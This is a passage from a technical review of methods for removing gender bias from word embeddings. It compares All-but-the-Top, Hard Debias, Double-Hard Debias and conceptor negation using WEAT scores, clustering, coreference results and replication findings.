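where r is the length of μ divided by the average length. With Mu and Viswanath's measurements, this is an increase of 13% for the Google News word2vec vectors, 17% for GloVe and 41% for their skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia. Real vectors do not meet these conditions exactly, so the figures only indicate the likely size of the effect.

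When the conditions fail, centring can change the order of scores as well as their size. Liu and Shu (2026) studied similarity between whole documents in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Subtracting a common vector leaves the distances between documents unchanged, but rescaling the results to length 1, as cosine does, can reverse a real effect. In one test, they cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and subtracted the mean vector. The average similarity was 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at forty and 0.32 at 150.

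Word frequency can also influence gender scores through cosine, because frequency affects vector length and cosine divides by length. Suppose a word of length 1 has a dot product of 0.6 with both "he" and "she", but the vector for "he" has length 3 and the vector for "she" has length 2. The cosines are 0.2 and 0.3, so the word appears to lean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove under idealised conditions that a word with no gender association in the text can get a WEAT association of zero only if the male and female terms are equally frequent. Removing a direction does not correct this unless it also evens out the lengths.

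### Why WEAT's effect size may not move

WEAT's effect size d stays the same if removal multiplies every association by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each. In the example with equally frequent pronouns, removal changes the associations of "programmer" and "homemaker" from 0.17 and −0.17 to 0.74 and −0.74, but d is 2 both before and after.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when each target set contains only one word, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words' associations. When they compared "dog" and "cat" using "womanly" and "manly" as the gendered terms, the associations differed by only 0.001, and d was 2.

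Removal can change d when the sets are larger. Suppose we add "manager", with the vector (3, 0.4, 1), to the first set and "hairdresser", with the vector (−3, −0.4, 1), to the second. "Manager" has the same gender coordinate as "programmer", but its longer vector gives it an association of only 0.08, and d is 1.88. After removal, "manager" and "programmer" both have an association of 0.74, and d rises to 2. If the added words had the vectors (2.6, 0.8, 1) and (−2.6, −0.8, 1) instead, removal would lower d from 2.00 to 1.94. In both cases, every word keeps its gender coordinate, and d changes because removal makes the associations within each set more or less equal.

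Schröder and colleagues observed the same problem in vectors from the language model DistilBERT. They compared two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles, and d was lower for the selection in which the male and female titles were further apart. A change in d after All-but-the-Top is therefore hard to interpret without the individual associations.

### Distances between neutral words

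Removing a direction affects the clustering test differently because, once the words are labelled, the test depends on the distances between them, not on comparisons with "he" and "she". Centring leaves these distances unchanged. Removing u subtracts (u · (w₁ − w₂))² from the squared distance between words w₁ and w₂, whether or not the male and female terms differ along u.

In the example, the squared distance between "programmer" and "homemaker" is 4.64, of which gender contributes 0.64, or 14%. Removing frequency leaves only the 0.64 due to gender, which could make it easier for k-means to separate words by gender.

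### Predictions for real vectors

The derivation leads to three predictions about All-but-the-Top when one uses it alone:

- It can correct a gender score that word frequency has distorted, but only to the extent that the removed directions carry frequency and the male and female terms differ along them.
- It leaves gender differences outside the removed directions in place.
- It can raise or lower a score based on cosines, even if the underlying gender difference stays the same.

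The first prediction depends on the average difference between the two lists of gendered terms. Not every male term is more frequent than its female counterpart, so some of the differences along a frequency direction may cancel out. If the lists are well balanced, removing the direction should have little effect on the dot-product gap.

The example exaggerates the changes in cosine. The frequency coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared length of "he", so removing it makes the vector much shorter. In the Google News vectors, μ accounts for only about 11% of the squared length of an average vector. The deleted directions account for a further share, which varies from word to word.

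A more serious simplification is that the removed direction contains only frequency. Suppose it is instead (0.96, 0.28, 0), which is tilted about 16 degrees from the frequency axis towards gender. With equally frequent pronouns, removing the frequency axis left the dot-product gap at 1.6, but removing the tilted direction reduces it to 0.4. Removing a direction tilted about 37 degrees, (0.8, 0.6, 0), changes the gap to −0.9, and "programmer" appears to lean female.

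The drop to 0.4 happens partly because the tilted direction mixes gender and frequency. Removing it leaves a blend of the two in which frequent words score as more female. Removing an impure frequency direction can thus introduce a new frequency distortion that happens to offset the stereotype. For a rare occupation that leans male, the same distortion would add to the stereotype.

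## Does All-but-the-Top on its own lower gender scores?

There is no good evidence that it does, mainly because hardly anyone has checked. Mu and Viswanath report no measure of gender bias in their paper or its appendices. Karve and colleagues published gender scores labelled "Mu et al.", but they removed a direction computed from gendered words, not from the whole vocabulary. The closest test that used the whole vocabulary whitened the embeddings instead of removing directions. GloVe's gender scores changed little in both the Karve study and the whitening test.

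### Family analogies

The closest thing to a gender test in the original paper is the "family" category of its analogy questions, which uses pairs like "boy" and "girl" or "brother" and "sister". After processing, accuracy went from 84.98% to 84.59% for word2vec and from 95.84% to 95.65% for GloVe. With 506 questions in the category, that is a drop of two correct answers for word2vec and one for GloVe.

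Analogy scores barely change in general because subtracting one word's vector from another's already cancels what the two words share. The subtraction does not cancel the gender difference between "boy" and "girl". If one of the deleted directions had contained much of the difference between male and female words, deleting it would have shrunk the difference that gender analogies depend on. The stable scores therefore suggest that the two or three deleted directions contain little of that difference.

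If male and female terms barely differ along a deleted direction, deleting it also can change stereotype scores, measured as the dot-product gap between two sets of target words, only slightly, unless those sets lie far apart along that direction. They might lie far apart along a dominant direction, so the gap could still change somewhat even if the family analogies do not.

The analogies are also an easy test. The question's own words are excluded as answers, and "sister" is probably one of the closest remaining words to "brother", so some questions would come out right even if the vectors had no consistent difference between male and female words. All of the words are gendered by definition. Hard Debias deliberately preserves gender in such words while removing it from "nurse", so a method can score well in this category and still change stereotypes a lot.

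### The experiment by Karve and colleagues

Karve and colleagues compared three treatments of published word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors: removing a single principal component, Hard Debias, and conceptor negation, the softer alternative to deletion. They then measured gender associations with WEAT.

Each treatment needs a list of gendered words and was tested with four: a short list of pronouns and family terms such as "he", "she", "brother" and "sister"; an extended list with words like "prince" and "hostess"; a list of first names; and all three combined. The table shows the lowest and highest effect size d across the four lists.

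| Target words | Vectors | Untreated | One component removed ("Mu et al.") | Hard Debias | Conceptor negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | GloVe | 1.78 | 1.74 to 1.86 | 1.20 to 1.24 | 0.13 to 0.78 |
| Career and family | word2vec | 1.81 | 1.70 to 1.79 | 1.55 to 1.59 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Career and family | fastText | 1.67 | 0.82 to 1.70 | 1.14 to 1.47 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Mathematics and arts | GloVe | 1.09 | 0.89 to 1.07 | −0.60 to −0.53 | −0.52 to 1.04 |
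| Mathematics and arts | word2vec | 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.00 | −1.17 to −1.07 | −0.49 to 1.10 |
| Mathematics and arts | fastText | 1.19 | 0.04 to 1.08 | 0.15 to 0.21 | −0.50 to 0.73 |
| Science and arts | GloVe | 1.34 | 1.21 to 1.27 | −0.51 to −0.45 | −0.20 to 0.93 |
| Science and arts | word2vec | 1.16 | 1.08 to 1.20 | −0.55 to −0.46 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Science and arts | fastText | 1.48 | 0.85 to 1.51 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.36 |

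Removing one component from GloVe and word2vec lowered the scores very little. Of the 24 scores (three tests, four lists, two sets of vectors), 20 fell, but the average drop across all 24 was only 0.06, and all remained statistically significant. The career and family scores moved least, perhaps because they start close to the maximum of 2, where d barely changes when the underlying gap does. The average drop on the other two tests was about 0.08.

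Hard Debias clearly reduced the association on the career and family test, but it remained large. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) reports a similar result for removing a gender direction, where d on career and family words fell from 1.62 to 1.33 with GloVe and from 1.75 to 1.16 with the Google News vectors.

Conceptor negation lowered the career and family scores more than either alternative, but on the other tests it had no advantage over Hard Debias. Its scores were closer to zero in 21 of the 36 comparisons, 12 of which are the career and family ones. On the career and family test, it also worked much better on GloVe than on word2vec, possibly in part because GloVe's vectors are typically longer and the same setting shrinks longer vectors more.

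Only for conceptor negation did Karve and colleagues check whether the vectors remained useful. The average score on seven word similarity tests rose from 59.9 to 61.9 for GloVe and from 60.9 to 61.8 for word2vec, and fell from 68.0 to 67.6 for fastText. So a general loss of information about word meaning did not cause the lower gender scores.

### The "Mu et al." column is a different method

All-but-the-Top computes its directions from the vocabulary, so it would produce one score for each test and set of vectors, but the "Mu et al." column has four, one for each list of gendered words. Karve and colleagues write that the method removes the first principal component of "the subspace", their term for the directions spanned by a word list. A companion paper, *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2019), likewise groups Mu and Viswanath's method with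 those that take principal components from a list of target words.

The column therefore almost certainly shows a variant of All-but-the-Top. It uses gendered words instead of the vocabulary and removes one direction, whereas Mu and Viswanath removed two from GloVe and three from word2vec. Karve and colleagues also describe their vectors as uncentred, whereas All-but-the-Top begins by subtracting the mean. These numbers don't prove that All-but-the-Top leaves gender bias intact.

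It may seem odd that removing a direction computed from gendered words hardly affects a gender score. The reason is probably that the words on such a list differ in many ways other than gender. Sedoc and Ungar illustrated this with vectors from two language models, ELMo and BERT, which produce a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. They could therefore compute principal components even from a list of two words:

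- With "man" and "woman" alone, the first component of the ELMo vectors separated the two words cleanly.
- When they added "Mary" and "John", the first component separated the names from the other two words.
- When they added "boy" and "girl" instead, it separated adults from children.

In the last two cases, removing the first component would delete a distinction unrelated to gender and leave most of the gender difference in place.

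Hard Debias avoids this problem because it centres each pair on its own midpoint, which cancels the difference between adults and children. Conceptor negation shrinks several directions at once, so it weakens gender even when gender is only the second or third component of the list.

For the short list, the first component could represent word frequency. Karve and colleagues took this list from Caliskan and colleagues. Its gendered terms include both "he" and "hers", and "he" is about 2,000 times as frequent as "hers" in the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used. If the component is frequency, this row would be closer to a test of All-but-the-Top than the others, and it would show that deleting a frequency direction lowers d by at most 0.20 for GloVe and word2vec. But Karve and colleagues did not examine what the component represents.

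### Why do name lists matter for fastText?

The exception is fastText. Removing one component had a large effect on its scores when the list contained first names:

| Word list | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Pronouns and family terms | 1.70 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Extended list | 1.70 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| First names | 0.86 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
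| All lists together | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The last two rows are similar probably because names outweigh pronouns in the combined list. Sedoc and Ungar point out that this happens when one computes principal components from a long list of names and a short list of pronouns.

Part of the effect may come from using names in both the treatment and the test. Karve and colleagues describe using male and female names as the gendered terms in WEAT, so removing a direction along which names differ directly changes the vectors of the words used in the test. But the same overlap exists for GloVe and word2vec, where the name list lowered d by no more than 0.13.

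The first component of the name list must therefore differ between the programs. For fastText, it may mostly reflect gender, because fastText uses spelling and English first names that end in "a" are mostly female. For GloVe and word2vec, it could instead reflect how common a name is or its country of origin. This is a guess, which could be tested by checking whether male and female names separate along the component in each set of vectors.

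The extended list lowered the fastText scores for mathematics and science considerably but left the career score unchanged. The component it removes must therefore affect the difference between science and arts words but not the difference between career and family words. None of these directions come from the full vocabulary, so the drop in the fastText scores is not evidence that All-but-the-Top would lower them.

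### Sixteen words

These tests are modelled on the lists of Caliskan and colleagues, in which each of the two target sets has only eight words. Across random splits of sixteen words into two sets of eight, d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.52, so it must be roughly 0.85 to reach the conventional threshold of p = 0.05.

A single word can also shift the score noticeably. Suppose eight career words each have an association of 1 and eight family words each have an association of −1, which gives a d of 2. If one career word switches to −1, d falls to 1.76. This change is larger than any Karve and colleagues found for GloVe or word2vec after removing one component.

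Comparing scores before and after a treatment is more reliable than comparing two unrelated scores, because the words stay the same. But it is unclear whether a fall of 0.1 on these sixteen words would also occur with sixteen others.

### Negative scores

A negative d means that the association has reversed. After Hard Debias, word2vec's score for mathematics and arts is between −1.17 and −1.07, so arts words are now closer to the male terms than mathematics words are. The reversed association is slightly stronger by this measure than the original, which scored 1.00. Karve and colleagues want scores close to zero, so reversing the association without weakening it is not an improvement.

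A high p-value can accompany a strong reversed association, because the test is one-sided and only detects associations in the stereotypical direction. With the extended list, Hard Debias gives word2vec a d of −1.14 and a p of 1.00. Treating every p above 0.05 as a success would include this result, although a test in the opposite direction would find a highly significant association.

Reversals are possible because Hard Debias removes only the component along the gender direction. Male and female terms still differ in other directions, and so do mathematics and arts words. Once the stereotypical component is gone, these remaining differences determine the sign of d. The remaining gap could be very small, but Karve and colleagues report only d and p, and d does not measure the size of the gap.

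Combining word lists can have the same effect. Karve and colleagues also computed a separate conceptor for each of the three basic lists and merged them with an operation they call OR, which keeps the long list of names from dominating. They recommend this version, which lowered d on career and family words to 0.84 for word2vec and 0.24 for fastText, but to −0.51 for GloVe. On mathematics and arts, d was between −0.48 and −0.46 for all three sets of vectors.

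### ELMo and BERT

Karve and colleagues ran the same tests on ELMo and BERT. They averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. For BERT, they used the last four layers. They did not apply Hard Debias, which they considered suitable only for static vectors.

| Target words | Model | Untreated | One component removed | Conceptor negation, four lists | Conceptor negation, OR |
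|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | ELMo | 1.79 | 1.79 | −0.61 to 0.70 | −0.85 |
| Career and family | BERT | 1.21 | 1.21 to 1.27 | 0.63 to 1.33 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics and arts | ELMo | 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.95 | −0.03 to 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics and arts | BERT | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Science and arts | ELMo | 1.32 | 1.31 to 1.38 | 0.41 to 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Science and arts | BERT | −0.91 | −0.91 to −0.90 | −1.23 to −0.38 | 0.97 |

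Removing one component changed almost nothing, which fits Sedoc and Ungar's finding that the first component of a mixed list often doesn't represent gender. Conceptor negation usually lowered ELMo's scores but had erratic effects on BERT's. On science and arts, BERT's untreated vectors had a reversed association, and the OR version changed the score from −0.91 to 0.97. Karve and colleagues suggest that the strength of the shrinkage may need tuning for BERT, or that their word lists fail to capture gender in BERT's vectors. They also found that BERT's scores vary widely between layers.

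Some of the BERT figures look unreliable. The untreated d for mathematics and arts is 0.23, with a p of 0.78. When the two sets are equal in size, every split of the words has a mirror image with the opposite d, so a positive d cannot have a one-sided p above 0.5. One of the numbers must be wrong, possibly because of a lost minus sign. The OR version also has the same d (0.97) and p (0.02) for two different tests, which may be a copying error.

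### Whitening a whole vocabulary

Very few tests, if any, apply All-but-the-Top alone, using directions computed from the whole vocabulary, and then measure gender association. Kresin and colleagues removed directions computed from gendered pairs, and Wang and colleagues combined the removal of a dominant direction with Hard Debias.

The closest substitute is *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026). They whitened word vectors to even out the variance between directions, estimating the mean and principal components from up to 100,000 vocabulary items without a list of gendered words. They did not include All-but-the-Top in their comparison, and they object that it discards information and requires choosing how many directions to remove.

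Their GloVe vectors had 100 dimensions and their word2vec vectors were the usual 300-dimensional ones from Google News. The gender scores changed as follows:

| Target words | GloVe before | GloVe after | word2vec before | word2vec after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names (with career and family words) | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
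| Science and arts | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59 |

For GloVe, whitening left all three gender associations strong and significant, although it changed the vectors substantially. The average cosine between random words fell from 0.192 to 0.040, and scores improved on all three similarity benchmarks, rising from 0.477 to 0.586 on WordSim-353. In a test of racial associations, d fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Whitening greatly reduces the influence of the dominant directions, so the persistence of the gender associations suggests that those directions were not their main source.

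word2vec gave the opposite result on two of the tests, where the associations were no longer significant. This is surprising if one expects the benefit to come from removing what all words share, because word2vec had less of it to begin with. Its average cosine was only 0.059 before whitening. Its scores also fell slightly on two of the three similarity benchmarks, from 0.686 to 0.661 on WordSim-353 and from 0.707 to 0.684 on STS-B, so it is doubtful that the whitened vectors represent meaning better.

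This could be because whitening, unlike deletion, divides each direction's contribution to the dot-product gap by that direction's variance. Noise in the weakest directions can then spread out the associations within each set of words, which lowers d even if the gender difference is still there. Alternatively, the original scores may have been inflated, as Ono and colleagues suggest. They warn against treating a lost association as evidence of less bias and recommend reporting the scores before and after whitening side by side.

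All-but-the-Top would help separate these explanations because it removes the strongest directions without amplifying the weakest. One could apply it to the same word2vec vectors with D, the number of deleted directions, set to values from 0 to about 10, and record each word's association along with d. The choice of target words would also matter, because Valentini and colleagues found the distortion by comparing frequent words with rare ones, and two WEAT sets of similar frequency would show little of it. Testing both kinds of comparison could show whether deletion corrects the effect of frequency, weakens the stereotype, or does neither.

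## Does removing a dominant direction help a later gender-removal step?

Removing a dominant direction first probably helps somewhat, at least for English GloVe vectors, but not necessarily because it removes information about word frequency. Wang and colleagues combined the two steps in Double-Hard Debias, which removes one dominant direction and then applies Hard Debias. In their tests, it clearly beat Hard Debias alone on clustering and in a program that resolves pronouns, but not on WEAT. Replications found a similar advantage in clustering, although far more gender information remained than in the original results. The direction was removed because it was thought to encode word frequency, but nobody appears to have shown that it does.

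### The "boy" experiment

Hard Debias subtracts a gender direction that it computes from pairs such as "boy" and "girl". Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency skews this direction, so that Hard Debias would subtract a direction that only partly captures gender.

To test this, they trained GloVe on a billion words of English and computed the difference vector for each of the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. They then sampled the sentences containing "boy" twice, retrained GloVe and compared the results. The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, while that of the man–woman difference changed by 1.8%. The cosines between the boy–girl difference and the other nine differences also changed more than the other cosines. Changing the frequency of "daughter" had a similar effect.

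Repeating sentences doesn't change the typical neighbours of "boy", so ideally its vector shouldn't change either. GloVe could keep the vector the same, because doubling all of a word's counts adds log 2 to each logarithm that GloVe fits, and the word's bias term could absorb that constant.

The experiment is only modest evidence that frequency interferes with Hard Debias. Part of the 5.8% could be noise, because GloVe starts from random numbers and its vectors change somewhat each time it is trained. Wang and colleagues do not report a second training run on the unchanged text. Changing a vector's length also doesn't alter its direction, so the changes in cosine matter more. But those affect only one of the ten pairs that make up the gender direction. Wang and colleagues do not report how far the combined direction moved or whether Hard Debias worked less well afterwards.

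When Valentini and colleagues made "he" rarer, they measured the effect on thousands of words, so these experiments are stronger evidence that frequency distorts gender comparisons. But neither study tested whether the distortion lies along a dominant direction.

### How Double-Hard Debias works

The method uses clustering to decide which direction to remove:

1. Subtract the mean vector from every word vector and compute the principal components.
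2. Using the original vectors, select the 500 words that lean most strongly male and the 500 that lean most strongly female.
3. Remove one component from the vectors and apply Hard Debias.
4. Sort the 1,000 selected words into two groups with k-means and record how well the groups match the male and female labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component, each time starting again from the centred vectors.
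6. Choose the component whose removal gave the lowest clustering accuracy. Remove it from the word vectors and apply Hard Debias.

For 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, this procedure selected the second component. For word2vec, it selected the eighth.

With its usual settings, All-but-the-Top would remove GloVe's first and second components but leave word2vec's eighth in place. For word2vec, the two methods share only the subtraction of the mean. Wang and colleagues did not test All-but-the-Top followed by Hard Debias, so their results cannot show how well that combination would work.

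Their pseudocode also repeats the quirk in Mu and Viswanath's formula that can leave a small shared offset in the processed vectors.

### Why the first step could help

The earlier example with coordinates for frequency, gender and topic shows how the method could work as intended. The difference between "he" and "she" was (1, 2, 0), a gender direction tilted towards frequency because "he" is the more frequent word. The table shows what happens to two occupations, without rescaling the results to length 1:

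| Treatment | programmer | homemaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.4, 1) | (−1, −0.4, 1) |
| Hard Debias | (0.64, −0.32, 1) | (−0.64, 0.32, 1) |
| Frequency removed, then Hard Debias | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Hard Debias alone removes too much gender, because it treats part of the difference in frequency as gender. "Programmer" ends up on the female side of the gender coordinate and "homemaker" on the male side, and the two words still differ in frequency. If frequency is removed first, the difference between "he" and "she" becomes (0, 2, 0), which lies entirely along the gender coordinate. Hard Debias then removes exactly that coordinate.

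Removing the plane spanned by the frequency axis and the original gender direction gives the same result. This holds for any removed direction *u* if a single pair of words defines gender, and approximately for ten pairs whose differences are nearly parallel. For neutral words, Double-Hard Debias therefore amounts to Hard Debias plus the removal of one extra direction. If that direction contains gender associations that Hard Debias missed, removing it will reduce them whether or not the direction is related to frequency.

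### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared Double-Hard Debias with Hard Debias and several other methods. The main results for GloVe were as follows:

| Measure | Untreated | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, top 100 | 100.0% | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| Clustering accuracy, top 500 | 100.0% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| Clustering accuracy, top 1,000 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
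| Coreference gap, type 1 | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Coreference gap, type 2 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| WEAT d, career and family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| WEAT d, mathematics and arts | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| WEAT d, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Analogies, total | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| Categorisation (Battig) | 51.2 | 50.0 | 46.7 |

"Top 100" means the 100 most male-leaning and the 100 most female-leaning words. A random split of these 200 words would score about 53% on average, because the test uses whichever assignment of labels fits better. The 51.5% for Double-Hard Debias is therefore no higher than chance, but the score for the top 1,000 is clearly above chance.

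Double-Hard Debias also did better than Hard Debias in the word2vec clustering test. Accuracy on the three lists fell from 79.5%, 74.3% and 79.8% with Hard Debias to 71.0%, 52.3% and 56.7% with Double-Hard Debias.

#### Pronouns

The best evidence for Double-Hard Debias comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Wang and colleagues trained the same neural network with each set of vectors and tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. If "she" replaces "he", the sentence goes against the stereotype. The gap in the table is the difference in score between the two kinds of sentence.

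Identifying the right person in type 1 sentences, like this one, requires knowledge of the world, whereas grammar is enough in type 2 sentences. The table gives the scores out of 100 used to calculate the gaps. It includes scores for "strong" Hard Debias, which neutralises every word, even words like "brother". OntoNotes is a collection of ordinary texts.

| Vectors | Type 1, fits stereotype | Type 1, against | Type 2, fits stereotype | Type 2, against | OntoNotes |
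|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77.7 | 48.2 | 82.7 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Hard Debias | 72.3 | 52.7 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 66.2 |
| Strong Hard Debias | 69.0 | 58.6 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 66.0 | 58.3 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 66.4 |

(The published gap of 29.0 for untreated vectors should apparently be 29.5, the difference between 77.7 and 48.2.)

On type 2 sentences, Double-Hard Debias improved both scores and raised their average from 75.1 to 85.0, compared with 79.4 for Hard Debias. The program got better at the task, and its OntoNotes score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues chose which component to remove by clustering, without using the coreference results, so the choice did not directly favour the method on this test.

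The type 1 result is more ambiguous. The gaps were close, at 10.4 points for Strong Hard Debias and 7.7 for Double-Hard Debias. The two methods scored nearly the same on sentences that go against the stereotype, so Double-Hard Debias had the smaller gap only because it did worse on sentences that fit the stereotype. This could still be an improvement if the program had been getting those sentences right by relying on stereotypes.

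Wang and colleagues give one score for each set of vectors and do not report how much the scores vary across training runs of the network. In another coreference comparison, *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020), the debiasing methods differed much less from one another than from untreated vectors. Repeated training runs would be necessary to know how much of the advantage over Hard Debias is reliable.

#### WEAT

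Double-Hard Debias lowered d for career and family words by only 0.02 more than Hard Debias did. For mathematics and arts words, Hard Debias brought d slightly closer to zero, although Wang and colleagues write that Double-Hard Debias consistently outperforms the other methods.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell trained GloVe ten times on the same text. Randomness in training alone made d range from 1.73 to 1.79 for career and home words, and from 0.57 to 1.08 for mathematics and arts. Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the same vectors, so this randomness did not directly affect their comparison. But a difference of 0.02 is much smaller than the difference between two ordinary training runs.

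The gains over Hard Debias were somewhat larger for word2vec. The effect size d fell from 1.80 to 1.73 for career and family, from 1.57 to 1.51 for mathematics and arts, and from 0.83 to 0.68 for science and arts. The p-value for science and arts rose only from 0.05 to 0.09, though Wang and colleagues emphasise that this association became statistically insignificant.

Hard Debias alone accounts for nearly all of the WEAT reduction in GloVe, so the first step of Double-Hard Debias contributes little to these scores. Later summaries can obscure this. For example, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes Double-Hard Debias as effective according to WEAT, which is partly true compared with untreated vectors.

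#### Usefulness

Analogy scores barely changed, but removing a dominant direction first may have lowered categorisation scores for GloVe. Double-Hard Debias scored 2.7 to 6.8 points lower than Hard Debias on all four categorisation tests. The average was 65.1 for untreated vectors, 69.1 after Hard Debias and 64.6 after Double-Hard Debias, so the extra step cancelled the gain from Hard Debias. Wang and colleagues conclude that there was no significant degradation, but they compare their method with untreated vectors and report no significance test.

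Some of these tests contain few words and all of them depend on k-means, so individual scores are not very reliable. Word2vec also had no comparable loss, averaging 65.6 after Hard Debias and 65.7 after Double-Hard Debias. The component removed from word2vec was the eighth, which accounts for less variance than any of the first seven, and this may be why removing it did less damage.

### Does the removed direction encode frequency?

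Wang and colleagues call the removed component a frequency direction, but they never compare words' positions along it with how often the words occur. In a blog post about the method, they describe clustering as a "proxy" for finding the dimension that encodes frequency. But the clustering step selects the component whose removal makes male-leaning and female-leaning words hardest to separate, and a component could meet that criterion without encoding frequency.

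Mu and Viswanath found frequency patterns in the first two components of word vectors, which gives some indirect support to the frequency explanation for GloVe's second component. The earlier studies of dominant directions and frequency did not examine word2vec's eighth component. If frequency were the main problem, removing the first component might also be expected to help most.

If removing a component lowers clustering accuracy, male-leaning and female-leaning words probably differ along it. The difference could be in frequency, which would fit Valentini and colleagues' finding that frequent words lean male in GloVe. It could also be in topic, such as sport versus fashion, in which case the component would carry part of the stereotype itself. Removing the component would lower clustering accuracy in either case.

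This is harder to settle because Wang and colleagues describe their method inconsistently. The text of their paper computes the components from the 1,000 selected words, but the pseudocode and the blog post compute them from the whole vocabulary. Other researchers differ too. George and colleagues describe the removed direction as one defined by the most gender-biased words, while WEFE, a software library for measuring and reducing bias in word vectors, computes the components from all words.

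The difference matters because k-means splits the 1,000 untreated words almost perfectly by gender. Gender must therefore be one of the main ways these words differ, and it probably contributes to their leading components. If the removed component was computed from these words, Double-Hard Debias may remove gender twice, using two different estimates of the gender direction. Components computed from the whole vocabulary are less likely to represent gender, but they could still reflect topics associated with gender.

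A direct test would be to measure the correlation between word frequency and position along the chosen component. Researchers could also fit a direction to word frequency, remove it instead of the chosen component, and then apply Hard Debias. If frequency is what interferes with Hard Debias, this should work at least as well as choosing a component by clustering.

### Problems with the comparison

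Wang and colleagues chose the component that gave the lowest clustering accuracy, then used clustering accuracy to show that the method works. The "top 500" test appears to use the same 1,000 words to choose the component and to test the method. Because k-means results vary with the starting points, the lowest of many scores will be partly due to luck, and the Hard Debias score was not selected in a comparable way.

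This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Half of the words in the "top 1,000" test weren't used to choose the component, and Double-Hard Debias still scored 8.6 points lower than Hard Debias on that test. A cleaner design would use half of the words to choose the component and report the accuracy for the other half.

The experiments do include one useful control. Wang and colleagues plotted clustering accuracy after removing each of several components and applying Hard Debias, and the second component stood out for GloVe. Deleting just any dominant direction is therefore not enough. But they report no results for three other treatments that would help explain the improvement:

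- removing the chosen component without applying Hard Debias
- subtracting the mean and then applying Hard Debias, without removing a component
- removing the first D components, as in All-but-the-Top, and then applying Hard Debias

The first of these is needed to tell how much removing the dominant direction contributes on its own, and the second is needed because subtracting the mean can change WEAT scores by itself.

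The two methods may also have treated different words. Hard Debias normally neutralises the whole vocabulary except for gender-specific words. *Unpacking Bias* (Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez, 2024) reports that the original implementation of Double-Hard Debias neutralises only the 1,000 words most similar to "she" and the 1,000 most similar to "he". This difference should not affect clustering much, since the tested words are among those with the strongest gender lean. It could affect coreference resolution, where the network uses the vectors of all the words in a sentence.

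### Replications

In *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021) tried to reproduce the GloVe results with the original code and vectors. Their WEAT scores matched the published ones, as did their analogy and categorisation scores for Double-Hard Debias. Some categorisation scores for other vectors differed. For example, untreated GloVe scored 50.0 on Battig instead of 51.2, which makes the drop to 46.7 a little smaller.

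The clustering scores were very different:

| Words | Hard Debias, published | Hard Debias, replication | Double-Hard, published | Double-Hard, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 59.0% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 66.5% |
| Top 500 | 62.1% | 80.2% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 68.1% | 80.2% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

In the replication, k-means could still separate the words by gender well above chance after Double-Hard Debias. The advantage over Hard Debias was 6 to 10 points, similar to the 7 to 9 points in the original. So the claim that Double-Hard Debias leaves less gender clustering than Hard Debias holds up better than the claim that it leaves almost none.

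Aekula and colleagues could not find the cause of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues did not specify the random starting point for k-means or whether they rescaled the vectors to length 1 before clustering. Aekula and colleagues tried several starting points, with and without rescaling, and reported the best (lowest) accuracies, so other choices would have given even higher ones. They also noticed that the lowest accuracy in the original plot is close to 70%, while the published table gives 59.5% for what they take to be the same words. Their own result of 70.4% agrees with the plot.

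The replicators could not run the code for the coreference test, so their study leaves the best evidence for the method untested. They did not contact Wang and colleagues, who might have resolved both problems. According to the replication's repository, *MLRC 2020 Double Hard Debias*, the ReScience journal rejected the report.

Aekula and colleagues also compared seven occupation words' similarity to "he" and "she". In the table, a positive number means that the word is closer to "he":

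| Word | Before | After Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.121 | 0.033 |
| homemaker | −0.112 | 0.033 |
| worker | −0.007 | 0.023 |
| doctor | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| programmer | 0.036 | −0.007 |
| politician | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| president | 0.083 | 0.034 |

The difference between the highest and lowest word shrank from 0.204 to 0.041, so the stereotyped contrast between "president" and "nurse" almost disappeared. But six of the seven words now lean slightly male, and WEAT would not detect this lean if both sets of target words shared it. Without figures for Hard Debias alone, it is unclear whether removing the dominant direction contributed to either change.

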